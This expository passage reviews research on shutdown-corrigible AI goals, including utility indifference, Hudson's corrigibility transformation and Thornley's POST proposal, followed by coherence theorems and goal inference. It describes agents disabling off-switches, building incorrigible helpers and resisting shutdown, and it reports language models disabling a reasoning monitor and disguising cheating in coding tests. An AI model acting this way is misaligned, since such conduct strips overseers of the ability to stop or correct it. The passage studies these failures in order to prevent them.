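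$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2)&\text{if nobody presses the button,}\\U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1)&\text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

with the payment

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

After a press, $a_1$ is in the past and $f(a_1)$ is a constant, so the agent maximizes $U_S$ by shutting down. Before a press, both branches have the same expected value, so the agent won't sacrifice anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely. It behaves exactly like an agent with the goal $U_N$ that is certain nobody will press the button.

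Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the aim for a switch between any two utility functions. If $U_S$ rewards polishing the floor and $U_N$ rewards mopping it, pressing the button changes the robot's task instead of shutting it down.

### Bad news and disobedient helpers

Soares and colleagues found that their construction gives an agent a perverse reason to press its own button when outcomes are bad, because it is compensated for shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ given no press is 10. The compensation raises the value of the shutdown branch to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

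An agent that can't build such an arm might commit to doing something destructive whenever events go badly, so that people press the button. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down after good news.

Armstrong had recommended applying the method to an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. This would prevent the trick with the arm, because the agent couldn't make the event depend on the coin. But people want a shutdown button so that they can respond to what the agent is doing, which means the agent can influence whether they press it by choosing what to show them.

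Another flaw is that the agent may build helpers that can't be switched off. Suppose the robot builds a machine to help with its task, and giving this machine an off switch would lower the robot's utility by 0.01. If nobody presses the button, the robot expects 9.99 with the switch and 10 without it. Suppose $U_S$ rates a helper that keeps running after a press at −1000. The compensating term $f$ is then $10-(-1000)=1010$, so the robot still expects 10 if somebody presses the button, and it leaves out the switch. Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between their own requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ until somebody presses the button can't give up any utility to keep its helpers obedient. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, so they take bad gambles.

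*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes using list-valued utilities, like those of Shakerinava and colleagues, to give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

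$U_S$ is also hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people if it stops its machinery at once, but may have to stay partly active for days if it must take everything down first.

### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, first posted in October 2025) gives a method for making almost any reward-based goal corrigible. A goal is the usual pair $G=(R,\gamma)$ of reward and discount factor, but the agent's current goal is part of the state of the world, so events can change it. People send changes, including shutdown, through designated channels.

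Let $P$ be the true transition rule, and let $P_C$ be a modified rule under which the agent keeps its goal whenever such an update would have changed it, while the rest of the world changes as before. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same under $P$ and $P_C$, whichever future states the modification applies to. The plain robot fails this test because it disables the switch under $P$ but would leave it alone under $P_C$, where a press has no effect.

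The transformation has four steps:

1. Add a free choice to every action, to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it.
2. For each action, predict the total discounted reward under the original goal if the agent refuses updates.
3. Pay the agent this predicted amount when it selects the action, whether it accepts or refuses, and add a bonus $\delta>0$ if it accepts.
4. Set the new discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the immediate payment.

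Write $a_1$ for an action combined with accepting updates and $a_0$ for the same action combined with refusing them. The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1],$$

where $Q_G$ is the prediction from step 2 and the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. With $\delta=0.5$, the robot's options have these values.

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
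|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

Because the robot can refuse without penalty, disabling the switch is a waste of effort. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing, so the robot does the task and lets people switch it off.

As with utility indifference, the agent gets the same payoff as if no update would take effect. But Hudson's prediction is about what would happen if the agent refused the update, whereas Soares and colleagues conditioned on nobody pressing the button. In the coin example, refusing a press doesn't turn tails into heads, so building the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of the arm, and the agent just watches the coin. Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem.

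Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from every *basic* goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed agent also has an optimal policy that, until the first update request, earns as much of the original reward as the original agent would. This second result assumes, roughly, that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Under the same assumption, no other corrigible goal yields more of the original reward when the agent's goal persists.

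The transformation also changes the goal's type. An ordinary reward can depend on the state that an action leads to, but $R_C$ is a function $S\times A\to\mathbb{R}$, and the agent receives it before the action has any results. The results matter only through the prediction $Q_G$. Hudson proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a goal of this type with a discount factor of 0 can make it willing to let people interrupt an action partway through. This supports Xu and Hubinger's suspicion that safe agents must be myopic. Rewarding the agent in advance also removes any reason for it to tamper with the goal, because a change would come too late to affect the reward.

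Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of helpers and successors, and adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but that list is much of what a designer would need to work out.

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal with probability 0.9, but the agent could first press a button to disable the tile. After 64 training runs in each of two settings, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of tests, about as often as the signal came. Ordinary agents did so in 6 and 8 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to disable the tile, and did so in 63 and 80 per cent of tests. When there was no signal, the transformed agents always reached their target. In the other world, agents collected fruit and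 could receive an update that changed which fruit they picked. Transformed agents accepted the update in about 95 to 98 per cent of cases, and ordinary agents in about 5 per cent.

A third experiment gave the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it noticed the cheating. When their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73.4 per cent of cases on average. With a transformed goal in the prompt, this fell to 1.0 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. But the transformed prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop mainly shows that they followed this instruction. The simulated worlds give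 better evidence for the method, because the agents there learned from the transformed reward itself.

Hudson lists several limits. An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone sends an update, and it may block updates as a side effect of something else. For example, the cleaning robot might lock a door to keep dirt out and lock out the person coming to switch it off. If the agent can block an update without giving anything up, the transformed goal gives it no strict reason not to. An agent that accepts every update from a designated channel is only as safe as the people who control the channel.

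### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes changing the structure of an agent's preferences instead of its rewards, by training it to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. Such an agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer among 10-step trajectories, and among 20-step trajectories, but have no preference between any 10-step trajectory and any 20-step one.

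This lack of preference differs from indifference, which a small improvement to either option can break. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding a single paperclip to the long one makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Under POST, no improvement creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose $X$ is a short trajectory, $Y$ is a long one, and $Y^+$ is $Y$ with an extra paperclip. The agent prefers $Y^+$ to $Y$ but has no preference between $X$ and either of them. A single utility function can't represent this, because it would need $u(X)=u(Y)$ and $u(X)=u(Y^+)$ but $u(Y^+)>u(Y)$. The goal is more like a separate utility function for each length, with no way to compare utilities across lengths.

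Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training an agent to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, using a reward that shrinks when it repeatedly chooses the same length. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and has to choose at random. Thorstad reports that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues used this reward to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which came close to the best possible results in small grid worlds.

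An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless. Thornley replies that a competent agent never considers any length impossible, so every real choice is between lotteries that give some probability to all the same lengths. Such an agent shouldn't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone with no favourite among five ice-cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one. The agent is therefore *neutral*, meaning that it never gives up anything to change how probable the different lengths are.

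In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting costs one paperclip.

| Move | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, with probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, with probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, with probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, with probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

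An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but a neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so it allows shutdown. The agent's goal is as bad as before, but no longer leads it to resist. As with Hudson's method, the guarantee holds only if resisting has some downside for the agent.

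Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a "safety tax" on performance, and compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, but not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad gives a similar example in which an agent has two steps to collect two coins but can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would still do so if the long run offered a thousand coins.

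Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as taxpayers prefer freedom to jail. An agent with POST has no preference between lives of different lengths. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly by its own standards, but its owner may care a great deal how long it keeps working.

Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and would comply. That may be true, but Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases where training has failed both to make the agent do what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. In those cases, a designer can't count on the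 agent to respect people's wishes.

Hudson objects that the proposal treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. A neutral agent ignores how probable each trajectory length is, so it may plan carefully for a future that will almost certainly not happen.

Thornley claims only that the agent will allow shutdown, which is a more important limit for editing goals. Suppose somebody wants to change the paperclip agent's goal to making staples while it keeps running. The change doesn't alter the length of the agent's life, and among lives of the same length it prefers those with more paperclips, so by Omohundro's argument it would resist. The designers could shut it down and start a new agent with the new goal, or train it to treat any change of goal as the end of its life. Hudson remarks that one can think of a goal update as a shutdown followed by replacement with a different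 agent, but POST would cover updates only if the agent classified them this way.

Even an agent trained to satisfy POST might not continue to satisfy it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences end up playing strictly dominated strategies, which would give them a reason to complete their preferences and might bring back a preference for longer lives. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this argument, and Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

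## Whether coherent choice requires a utility function, since 2018

The dispute over whether agents with incomplete preferences would complete them is part of a wider argument about whether advanced agents must have utility functions. Many writers on AI have held that an agent without a utility function can be exploited, so any sufficiently advanced agent will have one, or at least behave as if it did. If this is right, most alternatives to a utility function would not describe an advanced agent's goal for long.

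Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reconstructs the argument from two premises:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.

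It follows that such agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

### Paying to go in circles

The usual support for the first premise is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose a traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and will pay \$50 for each move to a preferred city. A traveller who starts in San Francisco will be back there after three moves, \$150 poorer and willing to start again. No utility function on the three cities fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher utility than the one before it in the cycle.

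Eliezer Yudkowsky used this money pump to argue that strong optimisation would remove such obvious losses, so people should not expect to see a highly optimised agent violate coherence in any way. But the money pump is an argument only against cyclic preferences. Thornley notes that Omohundro's early version of the argument overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

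The theorems people cite don't fill this gap. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker give conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, but none of them is about losses. *Dutch book* arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that assigns every possibility a nonzero chance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

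A critic replied in the comments that these are still theorems about coherence in a looser sense, and that a powerful AI might violate an axiom only in cases that never arise. Thornley answered that his target was a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. No theorem on the list states or implies this. The claim might still be true, but its defenders need money-pump arguments, which rest on disputable assumptions.

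### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the conclusion has very little content even if it is true, because the construction given earlier fits a utility function over histories to any behaviour. The traveller's utility function awards 1 for each leg of the circle, so the traveller is doing as well as possible. The construction also works for a robot that only twitches.

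The construction needs a small change if a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at once, which earns 1. If the robot stayed on, it would earn 0 for that step but could then follow the policy for ten more steps and earn 10. To make the original policy best, the utility function has to assign 0 to every step after the first departure from it.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow utility functions over whole histories, because they leave open what counts as an outcome. Most of the axioms also concern gambles, so in a deterministic world where the outcomes are whole histories, they require only a consistent ranking of histories. An agent lives through just one history, so whatever the agent does, an observer can rank that history highest.

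The axioms still rule out some preferences. The robot with an energy budget, described earlier, has preferences between gambles that no utility function can represent, even one defined on histories. Shah's construction reproduces only what an agent does, while the axioms also constrain its preferences between gambles it never faces. But the prediction about advanced AI was about behaviour. Shah concluded that an argument from intelligence to goals needs some further fact, for example that people will choose to build agents that pursue goals.

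### Which outcomes count as the same

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) asks what applying coherence to a real agent would require. The axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas the traveller makes actual choices over time. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, no series of choices is incoherent. If they are momentary states of the world, and one utility function on those states has to explain every choice, then the traveller is incoherent. Ngo finds three difficulties with the second reading.

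No theorem says that an agent must keep the same utility function over time. Ngo doesn't press this point, because a capable agent would usually protect its goal. Defining goals only over states of the world is a more serious problem, because it excludes reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world contains enough information to determine whether this happened, since records can be lost or forged.

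The third difficulty is that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. After the trip the traveller is older and remembers the journey. People ignore such differences, but the theorems allow an agent to care about them enough to reverse its preferences. To call the traveller incoherent, an observer has to group states by the features that people find important, and the theorems don't supply that grouping. Ngo suggested predicting behaviour with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the general argument.

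### Caring only about the end

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent in a deterministic world where only the state at some final time $T$ can have value. The agent's policy depends only on the time and the current state. They prove that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value.

The traveller has such a policy. Suppose that in each move the traveller can go to any of the three cities or stay put, and that only the final location matters. With one move left, a traveller in San Francisco would go to San Jose, although they could go to Berkeley or stay. So San Jose must be at least as valuable as either. By the same reasoning from the other two starting points, Berkeley and San Francisco must each be at least as valuable as the other cities. All three therefore have equal value, and the traveller isn't trying to end up anywhere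 in particular. The same is true of someone who always stays put.

If a policy chooses differently between the same reachable final states in two situations, it can be optimal only if those states have equal value. When such equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value. The result also holds approximately, since a nearly optimal policy requires nearly equal values. But it assumes that the agent receives no rewards before the final state. If each journey can carry its own reward, every policy is again optimal for some set of rewards. The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

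Restricting preferences to final states restores content to the claim, but it requires a reason to think an agent would care only about final states. One possible reason is that when training is based on later results, it penalises policies that waste resources going in circles, even though a theorist could invent a preference for circular histories that fits them. This is a good reason to expect outcome-directed behaviour from systems trained that way, but it is a claim about training and applies only to the results that the training measures.

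Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that the arguments still favour goal-directedness, because reasonable creatures that notice they are doing worse by their own standards will tend to stop. This pressure applies to a traveller who cares about money and location and hasn't noticed that they are paying to travel in a circle, but not to one who enjoys the round trip.

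Language models provide some evidence of such a tendency. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested whether models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when the models used more reasoning. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues observed that models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences leave them open to Dutch books and money pumps. These results are evidence against present models having a single utility function over the options tested. The improvement with reasoning fits Grace's account, although it is not evidence either way on whether the models care about those options for their own sake.

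### Options the agent cannot rank

Even with the outcomes fixed, a ban on cycles doesn't make preferences complete. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg ($A$) against a long-lost wedding album ($B$), and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar ($A^+$). The person prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but has no preference between either of these and $B$. This is a gap in the person's preferences rather than indifference, as is the lack of preference between short and long lives in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

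An agent with these preferences starts with $A^+$. A trader offers to swap it for $B$, and then to swap $B$ for $A$. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both. It then has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept the dollar too. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the start.

This pump is weaker than the traveller's, because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. Once the agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it considers worse than that option. Having given up $A^+$ for $B$, the agent refuses $A$ and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, since it has no preference between $A$ and $B$.

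Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down $X$ and now has to choose between $Y$ and $Z$. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it excluded $Y$ for being worse than $X$ while the agent considered $Z$ worse than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ would then be worse than $X$ too, so an agent that had looked ahead would have taken $X$.

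The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends each of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, objects that the agent has no reason to follow the rule once it holds the album. By then $A^+$ is out of reach, and nothing it can still get is better than $A$. The objection relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, known as decision-tree separability. So taking $A$ at the second step can't be irrational. But the two trades together are irrational, so the first must be the mistake. Gustafsson concludes that the agent has to keep $A^+$, and uses this requirement to build another pump in which incomplete preferences do force a loss.

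Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a claim about what advanced agents will do. An agent could easily keep a record of the options it has turned down, and would benefit from doing so. This seems right as a reply to the prediction about AI, since programmers can build agents that violate separability even if it is a norm of rational choice. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

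A drawback of the rule is that the agent's preferences alone no longer determine its choices. An agent that once turned down $A^+$ must keep the album when someone offers the egg, while another agent with the same preferences that never had $A^+$ may accept the egg.

### Committees with a veto

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) had already proposed a type for goals like this. The goal is a list of utility functions $u_1,\dots,u_n$, one for each "subagent", and every subagent can veto a change. The system prefers $y$ to $x$ when

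$$u_i(y)\ge u_i(x)\text{ for every }i,\quad\text{and}\quad u_j(y)>u_j(x)\text{ for at least one }j.$$

Two subagents are enough to represent the preferences in the egg and album example. Suppose the first gives $A^+$, $A$ and $B$ utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the second gives them 2, 1 and 3. Both prefer $A^+$ to $A$, but they disagree about $B$. A committee that starts with $A^+$ refuses to trade it for the album, so the money pump never starts.

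Wentworth showed that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided that they contain no cycles. The main example is a financial market, where a trade needs the consent of everyone whose holdings it changes. The market's later behaviour depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders, so in general no single utility function describes the market as a whole. Yet nobody can reliably pump money out of it. Wentworth suggested that human behaviour might be similar, because it also seems to depend on the path a person has taken. But a committee that fits someone's choices is an attribution, just as a single utility function is, and doesn't show that the person's mind contains separate agents. (Ngo's later work on coalitional agency also builds agents out of subagents.)

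The idea extends to gambles. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and proved that, with a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set.

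A committee that vetoes trades one at a time can still miss a sure gain. Suppose it starts with a plain egg ($A$), and a trader offers $B$ for it and then the egg plus a dollar ($A^+$) for $B$. The first subagent vetoes the first trade because its utility would fall from 2 to 1, so the committee misses the dollar it would have gained by making both trades. Thornley pointed this out, and Wentworth came to a related conclusion after a conversation with Nate Soares, who retells it in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

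### A contract to share the gains

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

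They could agree to give up these two vetoes. Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 20 of every 100 evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. The table gives the expected results.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
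|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/4 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David loses under the simple agreement, but both he and John gain under the random one. The random agreement leaves the number of anchovy evenings unchanged and turns 20 mushroom evenings into pepperoni evenings, which both want.

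Wentworth and Lorell claim that this trick works whenever a system ranks one option above another and can't compare a third with either, as with $A^+$, $A$ and $B$. If no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups, and numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. If they are right, incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system could always gain by completing them until it had a utility function.

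They present this as a sketch and list several weak points. John and David plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. The two also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find an agreement that both want. If they did plan ahead while trading, the value of each pizza would depend on later offers and could change, so the agreement would have to allow for updates.

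Whether the system as a whole gains also depends on how incomplete preferences apply to gambles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss cases of "opaque sweetening". Suppose a coin flip determines which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent can't rank one box's contents against the other's, so a principle called Statewise Maximality allows it to have no preference for the left box. Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer the left box, because that box offers the same chances of an egg and an album as the right box, plus a dollar either way. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance.

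The pizza agreement has the same structure. On any single evening it replaces mushroom with anchovy, or anchovy with pepperoni, or changes nothing, and the committee doesn't count any of these as an improvement. The agreement improves only the overall chances. Someone who accepts Statewise Maximality can therefore deny that the committee has a reason to sign, but under Stochastic Dominance the committee does have a reason. If John and David each maximise expected utility, both want the agreement.

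### Choosing among whole plans

In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops an alternative called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule compares whole plans, discards any plan it prefers less than another, and picks freely among the rest. It won't trade $A^+$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A$, because keeping $A^+$ is better. If it starts with $A$ and can reach $A^+$ through $B$, it won't keep $A$. The article proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including under uncertainty.

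Such an agent could also get the benefit of the pizza agreement without completing its preferences. If it can randomise, it rejects the plan of keeping both vetoes, because the third row of the table is better for both subagents. It can then follow a better plan for these particular offers and still have no general preference between anchovy and pepperoni. So Wentworth and Lorell show that trade-by-trade vetoes can be wasteful, but not that every agent with incomplete preferences has to replace them with a utility function. A single utility function might still be simpler to build.

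A remaining worry is that planning will make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect the article calls *trammelling*. In reply, the article gives the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to choose the hay. When agents face options they had not foreseen, their earlier choices can narrow what they may do later. The article proves that, in cases without chance events, this narrowing is limited no matter how many choices the agent makes.

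A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first step. A designer who wants an agent to stay neutral between being shut down and carrying on gains little if the agent is neutral before it picks a plan but then defends that plan against interference. Once the mule sets off for the water, it behaves like a mule that prefers water. To tell the two apart, someone would have to return the mule to the start many times, perhaps with a little extra hay in the bale, and see whether it still sometimes chooses the water.

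## Reading a goal off behaviour, since 2018

Anyone who keeps returning the mule to the start to learn its preferences assumes that it heads for what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that without an assumption of this kind, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is compatible with any goal. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

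### A planner and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it. An observer who knows the whole policy can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer teaches the observer nothing.

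Suppose a homeowner mops the floor whenever it is dirty, except when tired. All of these pairs fit.

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean floor | Does what best achieves the goal, but gives up when tired |
| A dirty floor | Does whatever the planner above would do for the opposite goal |
| Nothing | Follows the policy "mop unless tired", whatever the goal |
| To perform exactly the actions that the owner does perform | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

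The second pair is the first with both the planner and the reward function negated. If the opposite planner is defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the two pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. The third planner ignores its input, so it fits the behaviour when paired with any reward function.

A robot built to help this owner would clean the floor if it inferred the first pair and dirty it if it inferred the second. It has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss. The robot can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the owner's behaviour.

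An observer might hope to exclude the strange pairs by preferring simple ones, where the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why this fails:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the third or fourth pair, so these are about as simple as a pair can be.
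3. Reversing both parts of the first pair takes only two minus signs, so the second pair is about as simple as the first.

They also argue that the correct pair is more complex than the third and fourth, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and the policy doesn't contain that information. People disagree about this across cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements. This argument is a conjecture, and the other claims hold only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character description.

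People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that an AI would need some too, because it can't learn them from observation alone. Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness ask the easier question of how well a goal explains what a system does, but they too have to assume something about how a system with a goal would act.

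### Agents and devices

Several of these measures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer taking the *physical stance* instead uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. For Dennett, attributing a goal is justified when it helps people predict behaviour. Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

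*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* is a system described by the function it optimises. A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because the hypothesis that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

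Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g$ the same average over many possible agents. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon and occasionally takes a wrong step. Each possible device reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The middle columns of this table give $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$, so a lower number means a better explanation.

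| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Hundreds of millions to one for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to one for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to one for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to one for a device |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue route is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

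The result depends on which agents the observer considers. On one path, the triangle sets off towards the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. A device explains this path better than an agent with a fixed goal does, scoring 64.5 against the agent's 92.1 (lower is better). If the observer allows for agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent's score improves to 30.3 and it becomes the better explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

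Vanessa Kosoy's definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length. It asks how hard it would be to do as well as the system by luck. Draw a policy $\pi'$ at random, giving simple programs more weight, and compare its expected utility with that of the system's policy $\pi$:

$$g(\pi\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\bigr].$$

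If one random policy in a million does at least as well as the system, $g$ is about 20 bits. The system counts as pursuing $U$ if $g$ is much larger than $K(U)$, the length of the shortest program for $U$.

This comparison excludes the made-up utility functions that fit any behaviour by rewarding exactly the actions the system takes. A program for such a function has to contain the policy, so $K(U)$ is about as large as $K(\pi)$. A random draw produces $\pi$ itself with probability about $2^{-K(\pi)}$, so $g$ can't be much larger than $K(\pi)$, and therefore can't be much larger than $K(U)$.

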